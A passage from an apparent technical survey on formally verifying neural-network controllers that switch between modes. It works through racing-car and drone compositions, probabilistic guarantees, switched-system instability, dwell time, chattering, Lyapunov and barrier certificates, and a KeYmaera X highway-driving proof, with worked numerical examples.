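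Including the delay raised the total computing time for all four turns from 208 hours to about 36,500 hours, roughly 175 times as long. If each proof ran on one core and all 80 of the machine's cores were always busy, the work would take about three hours without the delay and 19 days with it. Every digital controller has such a delay, so a verifier cannot leave it out.

### How narrow the guarantee is

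The proof covers any number of segments in any order, but only if the car starts in a very small region. In the pre-region that the algorithm inferred, the car is between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall, a band 8 centimetres wide. Its centre could be anywhere in a 1.2-metre band without the car touching a wall, so the pre-region covers one fifteenth of the possible positions across the track. The heading can vary by about 0.006 radians in total, or a third of a degree.

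The speed has a single value, 2.4 metres per second. In the model, a car accelerating from rest approaches this speed but never reaches it, so the region does not include a standing start. The controller must also return the car to an equally small region at the end of every segment. The inferred post-region for the 90-degree right turn, for example, is again 8 centimetres wide.

The model also assumes that the laser readings are exact. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues had tested their verified networks on a real car. With all reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of the runs were safe, and faulty laser readings caused the crashes. The car crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered. The proofs therefore do not apply to a corridor with reflective walls.

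Ivanov and colleagues also trained single networks, without separate modes, to drive one complete track. The networks had up to 128 neurons per layer when they received the exact position and up to 256 when they received laser readings. None safely completed a lap. The researchers acknowledge that a larger network or another reward might do better, so this is evidence that dividing the task makes training easier, but it does not show that a single network cannot drive the track. The continuity argument about obstacles does not seem to explain the failure, because the car never has to choose between two ways around an obstacle.

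### Chaining controllers for a planned mission

On the racing track, the environment determines the order of the modes, but for a drone with a mission, a planner can choose it. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) start with a set of trained networks, each of which flies the drone towards one region, and search for a sequence of them that provably completes the mission.

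The user states the mission in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements about order, such as "reach A, and stay out of B until then". The method allows only missions that a drone can complete in finite time. It translates the formula into a finite automaton, whose states record how much of the mission the drone has completed. Each transition becomes a smaller task of reaching one region while avoiding others.

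The verifier tests a transition by computing reachable sets under the matching network. The transition succeeds if, after some number of steps, the computed set lies entirely in the target region and every earlier set avoided the forbidden regions. The final set then becomes the initial set for the next transition. If a transition fails, the search goes back and tries another. The output is a list of networks and the number of steps each will run.

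The racing-car proof requires every segment to end in a fixed region, so that any other segment can follow. Wang and colleagues instead use whatever set the previous network produces, so no region has to fit several successors. However, each new mission or initial set needs a new calculation. The search may also have to examine many orders. A mission to visit five regions in any order has an automaton with 32 states, but the regions can be visited in 120 orders, and the method stores a separate copy of an automaton state for each path that leads to it.

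They tested three missions for a drone with linear dynamics in discrete time:

- In the first, the drone had to visit two regions in either order and avoid two obstacles. The search found a proof in which the network for region 2 runs for three steps, followed by the network for region 1 for another three.
- In the second, the drone had to reach either of two regions. The designers had deliberately trained the network for region 1 on only 100 examples, and it never got there. The search then proved that the other network reaches region 2 in six steps.
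- In the third, the drone had to reach region 1 before region 2, and the search found no solution.

The third result is stronger than an ordinary failed proof. One of the computed sets lay entirely inside region 2, which the drone had to avoid at that stage. Since that set contains every state the drone could be in, the drone would have entered region 2 under that network. Another network might still complete the mission. The search can miss a valid sequence because the computed sets are too large and because it does not try every combination of networks.

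### When each mode succeeds only with some probability

Both proofs require every mode to succeed every time. Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, often produces controllers that succeed in most runs but not all. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) extend the compositional argument to such controllers in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*.

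Each controller in the system has entry conditions, exit conditions and a time limit. For any two controllers, either all of the first one's exit states must be entry states of the second, or none may be. The controller that has just finished therefore determines which ones the high-level planner may start next. The planner uses a small model in which controller c succeeds with probability p_c and any failure ends the mission.

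Their theorem states that if each controller succeeds with probability at least p_c from every one of its entry states, the complete system succeeds with at least the probability that the small model predicts. For a fixed chain of controllers, the predicted probability is the product of their p_c values. If p_c is 0.99 in every room, the system succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, over five rooms, but the bound falls to about 0.37 over a hundred. The racing-car guarantee covers an unlimited number of segments only because each mode is certain to succeed.

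The calculation also works in reverse. Given a target reliability for the whole mission, such as 0.95, an optimization program computes how reliable each controller must be, and training can concentrate on the one furthest from its requirement. If a controller stops improving, the program computes a plan that relies less on it. In the experiments, the system avoided difficult subtasks and did not train controllers that the plan never used.

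The theorem is sound, but it requires each bound p_c to hold for every entry state, and Neary and colleagues estimate p_c from trial runs. If a controller succeeds in all 299 runs from the same entry state, we can be 95% confident that its success probability from that state is at least 0.99. The probability may be lower from an entry state that the trials never sampled.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) replaces these estimates with proofs. Žikelić and colleagues note that earlier work on verified composition assumes deterministic dynamics, whereas their method, CLAPS, allows random disturbances and nonlinear systems. CLAPS represents a mission as a graph in which each node is a region and each edge is the task of getting from one region to another while avoiding unsafe states.

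For each edge that the plan needs, the method trains a controller together with a certificate V, which assigns a nonnegative number to every state. V is at most 1 in the initial states and at least some λ > 1 in the unsafe states. Until the system reaches the target or V exceeds λ, V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step.

These conditions limit the chance of failure because a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1/λ chance of ever climbing from 1 to λ. With λ = 100, the system avoids the unsafe states with probability at least 0.99. It also has to reach the target, because V cannot keep falling forever without becoming negative. Žikelić and colleagues prove a sharper bound, which matters when a mission has many edges, because their probabilities multiply. They tested the method in a simulated environment of nine rooms with random disturbances.

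*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) also computes a high-level planner for a building in which a learned controller crosses each room. It takes each controller's probability of success from a simplified model of that controller's behaviour. The guarantee holds only if there is a bound on the simplified model's error.

### Who chooses the next mode

The methods differ most in how the system decides which mode comes next, and therefore in whether there is a learned selector to verify.

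| Work | What determines the next mode | Learned selector verified? | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues, 2021 | The track; a network guesses it from laser readings | Yes | Reachable sets for each kind of segment |
| Wang and colleagues | A search before the flight | No learned selector | Reachable sets along the chosen sequence |
| Neary and colleagues | A planner computed from success probabilities | No learned selector | Theorem, with probabilities estimated from trials |
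| Žikelić and colleagues | A plan over a graph of regions | No learned selector | A certificate for each task |
| *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies* | A planner computed from a map | No learned selector | Simplified models with error bounds |

Only the 2021 study verifies a learned selector. The other four produce the high-level plan by explicit search or optimization, so the verifier does not have to work out which modes a network might choose. This is a good way to avoid the problem if the designer is free to compute the planner rather than train it, but it does not help when a hierarchical planner's selector is already a trained network.

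A computed planner must also determine when a mode has ended. Wang and colleagues switch after a fixed number of steps, which requires no detection. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism stops each controller as soon as it reaches an exit state, and they acknowledge that a system with limited sensors has to provide one. In the racing car, the learned exit detectors do this, and the proof also covers their mistakes.

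A designer can also write the switching rules by hand. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does this for the F1/10 car. In normal mode, a previously verified network steers at full throttle. If the laser detects an object within 1.2 units ahead, the car switches to braking and swerving, and it returns to normal mode only after six consecutive clear readings. An added cautious mode combines the same steering network with a controller that slows the car behind another vehicle. Because the original design always ran the car at full throttle, a proof for that design does not cover the network's steering at lower speeds, and the cautious mode needs its own proof.

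## Why safe modes can still be switched unsafely

A car that switches among the steering network, the braking manoeuvre and the cautious mode could be unsafe even if each were proved safe separately. A badly timed switch can start a mode outside its pre-region, and repeated switches can lead a system to an unsafe state even when each mode alone would bring it to rest.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

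The standard example has a two-dimensional state x = (x₁, x₂). Mode 1 follows ẋ = A₁x and mode 2 follows ẋ = A₂x, with

A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. In either mode, the state circles the origin clockwise about five times a second and shrinks towards it like e^(−t).

Without the shrinking, mode 1 would move the state around an ellipse 10x₁² + x₂² = constant, which is √10 (about 3.16) times as tall as it is wide. Mode 2 has the same ellipse lying on its side. Suppose the system starts in mode 1 at (1, 0). A quarter turn takes 0.05 seconds and ends at (0, −3.01), because moving along the ellipse multiplies the distance from the origin by 3.16 and the shrinking removes about 5%. If the system then switches to mode 2, the next quarter turn takes it to (−9.05, 0). Under a rule that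 uses mode 1 in the second and fourth quadrants and mode 2 in the first and third, the distance from the origin roughly triples every quarter turn.

Suppose the initial set contains every state within a distance of 1 from the origin, and states more than 4 away are unsafe. Each mode is safe on its own, since it never takes the state more than 3.16 from the origin. But under the quadrant rule, the system can reach an unsafe state within a tenth of a second.

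This example appears in Michael Branicky's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, with the same quadrants but matrix entries a tenth as large, so the state follows the same curves ten times more slowly. The larger entries appear in *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides from TU Delft. Later work, such as *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems*, cites a 1998 article by Branicky for this kind of instability.

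The outcome depends on where the switches happen. The table gives the distance from the origin after 20 quarter turns (about one second) for a system that starts at (1, 0).

| Switching rule | Distance after 20 quarter turns |
|---|---|
| Mode 1 only, or mode 2 only | 0.37 |
| Mode 1 in quadrants 2 and 4, mode 2 in quadrants 1 and 3 | 3.7 billion |
| Mode 1 in quadrants 1 and 3, mode 2 in quadrants 2 and 4 | 0.000000000037 |
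| Mode 1 below the horizontal axis, mode 2 above it | 0.37 |

With the last rule, the system completes half a turn in each mode, and each half turn multiplies the distance by 0.905. Branicky points out that the same pair of modes is stable whenever the switches all happen on one straight line through the origin.

### Waiting before the next switch

One fix is a dwell time, a minimum time that the system must stay in a mode before it may switch again. In this example, motion along the ellipse can increase the state's distance from the origin by a factor of at most √10, while the shrinking multiplies that distance by e^(−t). After t seconds in one mode, the distance is therefore at most √10·e^(−t) times its starting value. This factor drops below 1 when t exceeds ln √10, or about 1.15 seconds. With a dwell time of 1.2 seconds, every completed stay brings the state at least 4.7% closer to the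 origin, wherever the switches happen.

The bound is nearly tight. If the system switches every 1.1425 seconds, or 5¾ turns, a state that starts at (1, 0) in mode 1 still moves outwards by 0.9% during each stay in a mode.

Even with a dwell time, the state can temporarily move out to 3.16 times its earlier distance during a stay, so a safety proof has to allow for that growth. Waiting can also be dangerous. At 10.5 metres per second, a car that has to wait 1.15 seconds before it may yield travels 12 metres, which is longer than the crossing area in the left-turn experiments.

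Modes such as yielding and proceeding also lead to different places, so a system that keeps switching between them may never settle at one point. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, analyzes this case using contractions, which bring any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. If the dwell time is T seconds and every mode acts as a contraction over any stay of T to 2T seconds, then all trajectories approach the same bounded set. Longer stays need no separate condition because they can be divided into pieces of T to 2T seconds. In the two-mode example, any T above 1.15 seconds works, even if the two modes circle different points.

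### Chattering and Zeno behaviour

Without a dwell time, a system may chatter, switching back and forth at nearly every opportunity. The extreme case is Zeno behaviour, in which a system makes infinitely many switches in a finite time. Suppose an idealized ball's first flight lasts one second, each later flight lasts 80% as long as the one before, and each bounce counts as a switch. The ball then makes infinitely many switches in five seconds. The racing car's limited speed rules out Zeno behaviour.

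A verifier that computes the reachable set one switch at a time would cover 4.94 seconds of this motion after 20 bounces and would never reach five seconds. Chattering involves only finitely many switches, but at each one the verifier has to either follow more branches or merge them and lose precision.

Many proofs, such as Branicky's, exclude Zeno behaviour by assuming finitely many switches in finite time. A hierarchical planner with a digital clock needs no such assumption about its selector, because the selector cannot switch more often than its triggers occur, but it can still chatter.

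### When sensor error keeps changing the mode

Chattering can cause a collision in the obstacle example, where the selector steers the vehicle right at a speed of 2 if y ≥ 0 and left at the same speed otherwise. That planner was safe with exact readings, but suppose the selector runs every 0.01 seconds and its reading of y may be wrong by up to 0.05.

If the vehicle is at y = 0.01, an error of −0.05 produces a reading of −0.04. The selector chooses "left", and at the next trigger the vehicle is at −0.01. An error of +0.05 then produces a reading of 0.04, so the selector chooses "right" and the vehicle returns to 0.01. If the errors keep alternating, the vehicle is still near the centre when it reaches the obstacle. Some sequence of errors can cause a collision from every start with |y| < 0.05, and these starts make up 5% of the initial set. Either planner would have avoided the obstacle if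 it had stayed active.

If sensor errors are independent and every value between −0.05 and 0.05 is equally likely, the chance that a vehicle starting at 0.01 stays near the centre long enough to collide is below one in 10³⁰. But real sensor errors may be correlated, and a proof that allows any error up to 0.05 has to cover the worst sequence of errors.

In simulations from *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), a controller trained by reinforcement learning steered a vehicle safely past an obstacle when it started at y = −0.15, but measurement noise of magnitude 0.1 caused a crash when it started at y = 0.

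Hysteresis prevents the collision in the obstacle example. The selector makes its first choice as before, then keeps its mode unless the reading crosses zero by more than 0.1. If it first chooses "right", the reading was at least 0, so the vehicle's true position was at least −0.05. By the next trigger, the vehicle is at −0.03 or further right, and the reading is at least −0.08. Switching to "left" would require a reading below −0.1, so the vehicle keeps moving right. After two seconds it is at 3.95 or beyond, well clear of the obstacle. The same argument with the signs reversed covers "left".

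The selector now has a memory, so at y = 0.03 one vehicle may be steering right and another left because their first readings had different errors. A verifier that tracks each set of positions together with its mode starts with "right" on [−0.05, 1] and "left" on [−1, 0.05]. After two seconds these sets become [3.95, 5] and [−5, −3.95], which proves safety. If the verifier ignored the memory, it would have to allow both modes whenever the reading lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Its computed set would then include vehicles that hover near the centre until they collide, and it would return "uncertain".

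Running the selector less often would also work here. If it ran every 0.05 seconds, the vehicle would move 0.1 between readings, far enough to leave the zone where an error can reverse the choice. But the planner would react more slowly to everything else.

The calculation is easy because the vehicle has one relevant coordinate and the error has a known limit. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022), which uses camera images to guide a robot, states that establishing robustness is far from trivial for hybrid controllers, unlike for smooth systems.

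### Lyapunov functions across a switch

Following every switch is impractical when a system may switch indefinitely. An alternative proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to every state x. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory until the system reaches the target. In the two-mode example, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² is a Lyapunov function for mode 1 and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² for mode 2. Each falls like e^(−2t) while its own mode is active.

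These functions also show what goes wrong under the quadrant rule. When the system switches from mode 1 to mode 2 on the vertical axis, x₁ is zero, so V₁ is x₂² and V₂ is 10x₂², and the value for the active mode jumps tenfold. The next quarter turn reduces it by only 9.5%, and then another switch multiplies it by ten.

A common Lyapunov function decreases in every mode, so it proves stability however the system switches. The two-mode example therefore cannot have one. The TU Delft slides also state the converse theorem that if a switched system is globally stable, uniformly over all switching signals, then a common Lyapunov function exists.

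A common function may exist but be hard to find. Quadratic functions are the usual first choice because a computer can search for them efficiently. The slides give a pair of modes that is stable under any switching but has no common quadratic function. Taking the largest of several squared terms gives a common function for that pair.

Testing many switching patterns, even every periodic one, does not reliably show that a system is stable under arbitrary switching. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system that converges exponentially under every periodic switching pattern but is not uniformly stable under arbitrary switching.

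If the selector follows a rule, a proof only has to cover the switches that rule permits. The method of multiple Lyapunov functions uses this by giving each mode i its own function Vᵢ. In Branicky's theorem, Vᵢ must not rise while mode i is active, and whenever the system returns to mode i, Vᵢ must be no higher than when that mode last began. Vᵢ may rise while other modes are active. These conditions keep a system near the target if it starts close enough. The TU Delft version also guarantees convergence if each mode would converge on its own and Vᵢ falls by a definite amount between one start of mode i and the next.

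A simpler method is to choose functions that agree where the modes switch. When the modes switch on the horizontal axis, V₁ and 10V₂ agree because both equal 10x₁² there. Using V₁ below the axis and 10V₂ above it gives one continuous value that always falls, which proves that the last rule in the table is stable. This does not work for the quadrant rule, because V₂ would have to be scaled by 10 to match V₁ on the horizontal axis and by 0.1 to match it on the vertical axis.

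### Planning a switch into the next region of attraction

Branicky's condition refers to the history of every mode, so it is hard to apply to systems with many modes. In *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner*, Meng and Fan (2023) consider only the current mode and the next one. A mode's region of attraction is the set of states from which its controller brings the system to the mode's target. They require the system to be within a small distance ε of the current mode's target when it leaves that mode, and inside the next mode's region of attraction when it enters the next mode.

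Each mode has settings, such as a speed and a waypoint for a car. One network controls the plant for given settings, and another supplies a Lyapunov function V. A third network estimates the largest number c for which every state with V ≤ c lies in the region of attraction. During operation, a planner adjusts the current mode's settings by gradient descent so that the state at the next switch lies inside the next mode's region. This usually takes three to ten steps. The planner takes the next mode's settings as given.

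Their theorem includes a safety margin because the system may leave the current mode slightly off target. Let h(x*) be the state in which the next mode would begin if the system left exactly at the target x*. The switch can magnify a small error by a factor of up to K. For the next mode, suppose that V lies between α and β times the distance from the target. The theorem then requires

V(h(x*)) ≤ (α/β)c − αKε.

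For example, if α = 1, β = 2, c = 4, K = 3 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1.97. A state with V = 1.97 is at most 1.97 from the target. The error at the switch can increase that distance by 0.03, to 2. At that distance V is at most 4, the value of c, so the system enters the next region of attraction.

Meng and Fan tested the method in three simulations. In the first, a car drove along 25 randomly generated routes, each with ten segments that were either icy or had good grip. The method made the car slow down and turn slightly left before an icy bend, and in the route they illustrate, it was the only one that kept the car on the road. It reduced the remaining distance to the goal by 67–75% compared with the alternatives and needed less than a tenth of the computing time of model predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes a short-term plan.

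In the second simulation, a hopping robot crossed 25 mazes. The method got the robot closest to the goal, but one reinforcement-learning method had fewer collisions, apparently because its robot often left the valid area before it could crash. In the third simulation, which used a two-legged walker, the method nearly matched a reachability-based controller. It learned to reach several gaits in less than six hours, while the reachability-based controller takes 36 hours to learn one.

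These test results are good, but they do not prove that the learned controllers meet the theorem's conditions. Meng and Fan acknowledge that their networks may violate the Lyapunov conditions in parts of the state space. They estimate each region of attraction using 1,000 to 10,000 simulated starts, so they could miss a failure between the sampled states. They also assume exact knowledge of the state and no disturbances.

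The planner also uses a simplified margin. Computing α, β and K for every setting would take too long, so Meng and Fan replace α/β with 0.9 and αKε with 0.01 throughout. In the numerical example above, the planner would accept values up to 3.59, although the theorem allows only 1.97. The real constants may be more favourable, but the method does not check them.

### Formal checks of the switching condition

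*Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) derives formal rules for proving stability with multiple Lyapunov functions. Its rule for state-dependent switching requires two modes' Lyapunov functions to have equal values at any state where the system can switch between those modes in either direction. The user still has to supply suitable functions.

*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) automates that step by training a network to serve as Vᵢ for each mode i. The solver dReal then searches for a state where Vᵢ is not positive or does not fall, or where Vⱼ is not smaller than Vᵢ at a permitted switch from mode i to mode j. Any such state goes into the training data, and the process repeats until dReal finds none outside a small ball around the target.

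One test by Huang and colleagues resembles Branicky's example, with two linear modes that can diverge under unrestricted switching. The test allows switches only in two small squares, and dReal confirms that the conditions hold. The quadratic functions V₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² and V₂ = 2x₁² + x₂² also satisfy them, so neural networks are not necessary here. The strict condition can never hold under arbitrary switching, which Huang and colleagues describe as a special case of their framework, because V₁ would have to be both smaller and larger than V₂ at the same state.

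Their claim that every trajectory starting in the checked region ends near the target has a more serious problem. A trajectory can leave that region, and the conditions do not apply outside it. In their three-mode nonlinear example, the region is a disc of radius 3, and mode 1 follows ṡ = −s + 2s²v and v̇ = −v. Solving these equations from s = v = 2, inside the disc, shows that s grows to infinity within 0.15 time units. Switching cannot prevent this, because the trajectory never passes through the square where a switch to mode 2 is possible.

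The usual fix is to limit the claim to a region of attraction. The verifier chooses a level c such that, for every mode, all checked states with Vᵢ ≤ c lie strictly inside the disc. A system that starts below c cannot leave the disc, because the value decreases during each mode and at each switch.

Huang and colleagues take the dynamics of each mode as given and do not use neural controllers. Other recent work verifies neural controllers but does not cover switching between them. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to verify the Lyapunov conditions for a network that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together for a plant with known discrete-time dynamics, then formally verifies stability over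 a continuous region of states.

A proof for a hierarchical planner would have to combine these results. The verifier would need a Lyapunov function for the closed loop with each low-level network and would have to check the switching condition at every state where the selector might change the mode. Huang and colleagues specify those states as explicit boxes. With a learned selector, the verifier would have to compute them from bounds on the selector's output. If those bounds are loose, they could include switches that violate the condition but never happen.

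## Guarantees without a time limit, and repair when a proof fails

Many reachability proofs cover only a fixed period. Clavière and colleagues analysed 20 seconds of an aircraft encounter, and the VerticalCAS benchmark covers ten steps. That can be enough for a manoeuvre with a clear end, such as a left turn, but a car may follow another on a highway for hours. A 20-second analysis may find no collision even if the car ends that period too close and too fast to stop in time.

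A longer horizon only postpones this problem, and overestimation can grow with every added step. An invariant replaces all those steps with one. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give three conditions under which a set of states proves safety for all time:

- The set contains every initial state.
- From every state in the set, one step of the closed loop leads to a state in the set.
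- The set contains no unsafe state.

The system starts in the set, so it is still there after one step, and therefore after two, and so on without end.

A reachability tool sometimes finds an invariant while computing reachable sets. If the set for one step lies inside the set for the step before, all later states stay in that earlier set. Kresse and colleagues accept this as a proof of safety for unlimited time if no set computed so far overlaps the unsafe set. With loose bounds, the sets may keep growing, so that the tool never finds an invariant. The alternative is to propose an invariant and check it.

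### Barrier certificates for a system with modes

A barrier certificate is a function B that describes an invariant as the set of states where B ≤ 0. For a plant that moves continuously, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) requires that B ≤ 0 at every initial state, that B > 0 at every unsafe state, and that B is decreasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero. B cannot become positive along a trajectory from an initial state, because it changes continuously and would first have to pass through zero, where it is decreasing.

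In discrete time, B could go from negative to positive without ever equaling zero, so the condition has to limit the next value directly. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) requires the next value to be less than λB(x) at every safe state x, for some constant λ between 0 and 1. B can then rise, for example from −1 to −0.6 with λ = 0.5, but it can never become positive if it starts at or below zero.

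*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) explains that a hybrid system needs a function φ_q for each mode q. Each function must satisfy the conditions for the flow in its own mode, and every switch adds one more condition. If the system can switch from mode q to mode r at state x, and φ_q(x) ≤ 0, then φ_r must also be at most zero at the state just after the switch.

The two spiralling modes fail this extra condition under the quadrant rule. For the same initial and unsafe sets as before, φ₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² − 10 is a barrier certificate for mode 1 alone, and φ₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² − 10 is one for mode 2. But when the system switches from mode 1 to mode 2 at (0, −3.01), φ₁ is about −0.9 and φ₂ is about 81.

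The flow condition also has several versions. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) uses φ̇ ≤ λφ, with a constant λ for each mode. If λ = 0, φ may never rise, which the paper describes as too restrictive to be useful for hybrid systems in general. A negative λ lets φ rise while it is below zero, but the maximum rate shrinks as φ approaches zero.

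### Where the learned selector enters

Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary vehicle d metres ahead. Its selector runs every half second and picks one of two low-level planners, "cruise", which holds the speed, or "brake", which slows the car by 5 metres per second squared. States with d < 0 are unsafe. If s is the time left until the next trigger, the following functions work:

φ_brake = v²/10 − d

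φ_cruise = v²/10 + vs − d

The term v²/10 is the stopping distance, and vs is the distance the car covers before it can start to brake. Each function stays constant while its mode is active and the car is moving, so the flow conditions hold with λ = 0.

The switches remain to be checked. Choosing "brake" at a trigger is always acceptable, because φ_cruise with s = 0 is the same as φ_brake. Choosing "cruise" resets s to 0.5 and is acceptable only if d ≥ v²/10 + 0.5v. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, or 50 metres if it first cruises for another half second. If the selector picks "cruise" at 45 metres, the car will be 35 metres away at the next trigger and unable to stop in time.

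With a learned selector, the guard for "cruise" is the network's decision region, the set of all states where it selects "cruise". The proof therefore requires that this region contain no state from which the car can stop if it brakes now but not if it waits. At 20 metres per second, that means any distance from 40 metres up to 50. A network verifier can search for such a state without computing the car's motion over time. If the verifier's bounds are loose, it may fail to rule out such a state, but a selector trained to brake from 60 metres would leave a margin.

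With neural low-level planners, the flow conditions also involve networks. Verification also requires finding the functions, and Zhou and Tripakis describe discovering invariants automatically as hard and, in general, undecidable.

### Splitting the one-step check

A single tool may be unable to verify even one step. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, can handle the plant's equations but not a large network. A network verifier can handle the network but cannot express most plants.

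Zhou and Tripakis therefore insert an intermediate statement, called a bridge, between the network and the plant. The network verifier proves that each state in the proposed invariant, paired with the network's output for that state, satisfies the bridge. The SMT solver then proves that the plant moves from any pair satisfying the bridge to a state in the invariant.

The bridge has to link outputs to the states that produce them. In the paper's example, a counter should cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. A bridge that only requires the output to be −1 or 1 would permit adding one at 3, which leads to 4. A bridge that pairs −1 with states 0 to 2, and 1 with state 3, is enough.

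The algorithm builds the pairs automatically. It starts with the whole invariant as one piece and bounds the network's output there. If the solver cannot confirm that every next state lies in the invariant, the algorithm checks whether they all lie outside it, which would refute the proposed invariant. If neither check succeeds, it cuts the piece in half along each dimension and repeats the process on the smaller pieces. This could continue forever, but it always stopped in the experiments.

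The tests involved an object moving through a two-dimensional maze, with networks of two layers and 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer. The proposed invariant was a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region. In half of the 18 cases, the object covered an unpredictable 50% to 100% of each commanded move. The split check settled every case in less than six seconds. For a deterministic case with 56 neurons per layer, the solver took 0.42 seconds with the split and 20 minutes without it. Without the split, it reached the one-hour limit on every larger network.

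Seventeen of the 18 proposals were invariants. The algorithm refuted the other, which shows only that this rectangle is not an invariant for that network. The object would leave from part of the rectangle, but it might never reach that part. The method works only in discrete time, and the user has to supply the proposed invariant.

A bridge for a hierarchical planner could record each piece's possible modes as well as its possible commands. Cutting would leave most pieces with one mode, but some would always lie across the selector's boundary. The proof could still succeed if either planner would keep the system in the invariant from those pieces.

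### A chain of certificates

A single certificate for a large region can be hard to train and to verify. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) splits the region instead. In its example, a spacecraft has to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that falls from about 0.22 metres per second when it is 10 metres away to 0.2 at the dock.

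Each certificate V proves both safety and arrival in much the same way as those of Žikelić and colleagues, but the guarantee is certain because the model has no random disturbances. V is at most β in the initial states and above β in the unsafe states, and it must fall by at least ε at every step until the spacecraft reaches the goal. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ and assign the goal a value of −10, so if V stays above −10, the conditions alone would allow the spacecraft to take 110 million steps to reach the goal.

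They trained controller and certificate together, used a network verifier to find violations, and added points near each violation to the training data. For a starting area of 6 by 6 metres around the dock, two of five attempts succeeded within 12 hours, but none did for 8 by 8 metres. These attempts used a simplification that fixes V in advance in the goal and unsafe regions. Without it, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, on the smallest area.

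In the chained version, the innermost controller docks the spacecraft from a small area. The next controller must bring the spacecraft to any state where the innermost certificate's value is at most β, and further controllers extend the area in the same way. A chain of five covered 22 by 22 metres, more than 13 times the largest area for a single certificate. The reported time of 5.7 hours includes only the fastest of five training attempts at each stage.

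The system is a hierarchical planner because it has several low-level networks and a rule that switches among them. Its handovers are safe by construction, because the guard for each switch is the region where the next certificate already holds. The spacecraft can only move down the chain, so it switches at most four times and cannot chatter. But the designers trained the controllers to fit their certificates and derived the switching rule from those certificates, so a planner with a separately trained selector would still need the check from the cruise-and-brake example. Like the maze proofs, these certificates cover discrete time steps.

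### A symbolic proof for highway driving

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about programs that combine computation with physical motion. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program α. The program can contain differential equations, free choices and a loop that repeats any number of times, so a proof can cover a trip of any length. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic.

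Their model has two cars on a single straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits. The controlled car reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and its brakes always deliver at least a deceleration b, though perhaps not their maximum. When it drives behind, the invariant requires a gap of at least one car length L now and still more than L if both cars brake to a halt:

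gap > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + L

Here v is the controlled car's speed, w is the speed of the car in front, and B is that car's maximum braking. If both drive at 30 metres per second, with b = 4 and B = 8, the gap must exceed 56.25 metres plus L. The controlled car needs another 30 metres to hold its speed until its next reaction, up to one second later. Prebet and colleagues proved the model safe using symbols rather than these numbers, so the result holds for all parameter values that meet the model's basic constraints.

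The theorem covers every controller that respects such conditions. To apply it to a network, a verifier must show that the network picks a permitted action in every state of the invariant. The network in this study scores three actions (brake, hold speed or accelerate), and the car takes the highest-scoring one. In effect, the network is a learned selector that chooses among three very simple low-level planners, and the question about its decision region has the same form as in the cruise-and-brake example.

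The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. Their "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained two networks of their own, but neither passed. The second was smaller, and its training included sudden braking by other cars.

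| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Simulated crashes, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

A forbidden action does not always cause a crash, because the car in front may not brake. The simulations started from states the verifier had found, and they confirmed that many of the violations were dangerous. The networks can't be ranked by these counts, because the first check involved two cars and the second up to five.

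The second network had caused no crashes in 1,000 random tests with a braking car in front, so testing had missed thousands of dangerous states. In 221 of the later simulations, the car crashed even when it braked, which the theorem rules out. These crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

The study leaves out lane changes, and its proof relies on the two cars never passing each other. The theorem also covers the case where the controlled car is ahead of the other, but the networks were checked only for the case where it is behind. With more than two cars, the check assumes that each car is faster than the one behind it. A planner that chooses between following and overtaking would need a larger model, with an invariant for each behaviour and conditions for switching between them.

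### After an "uncertain" verdict

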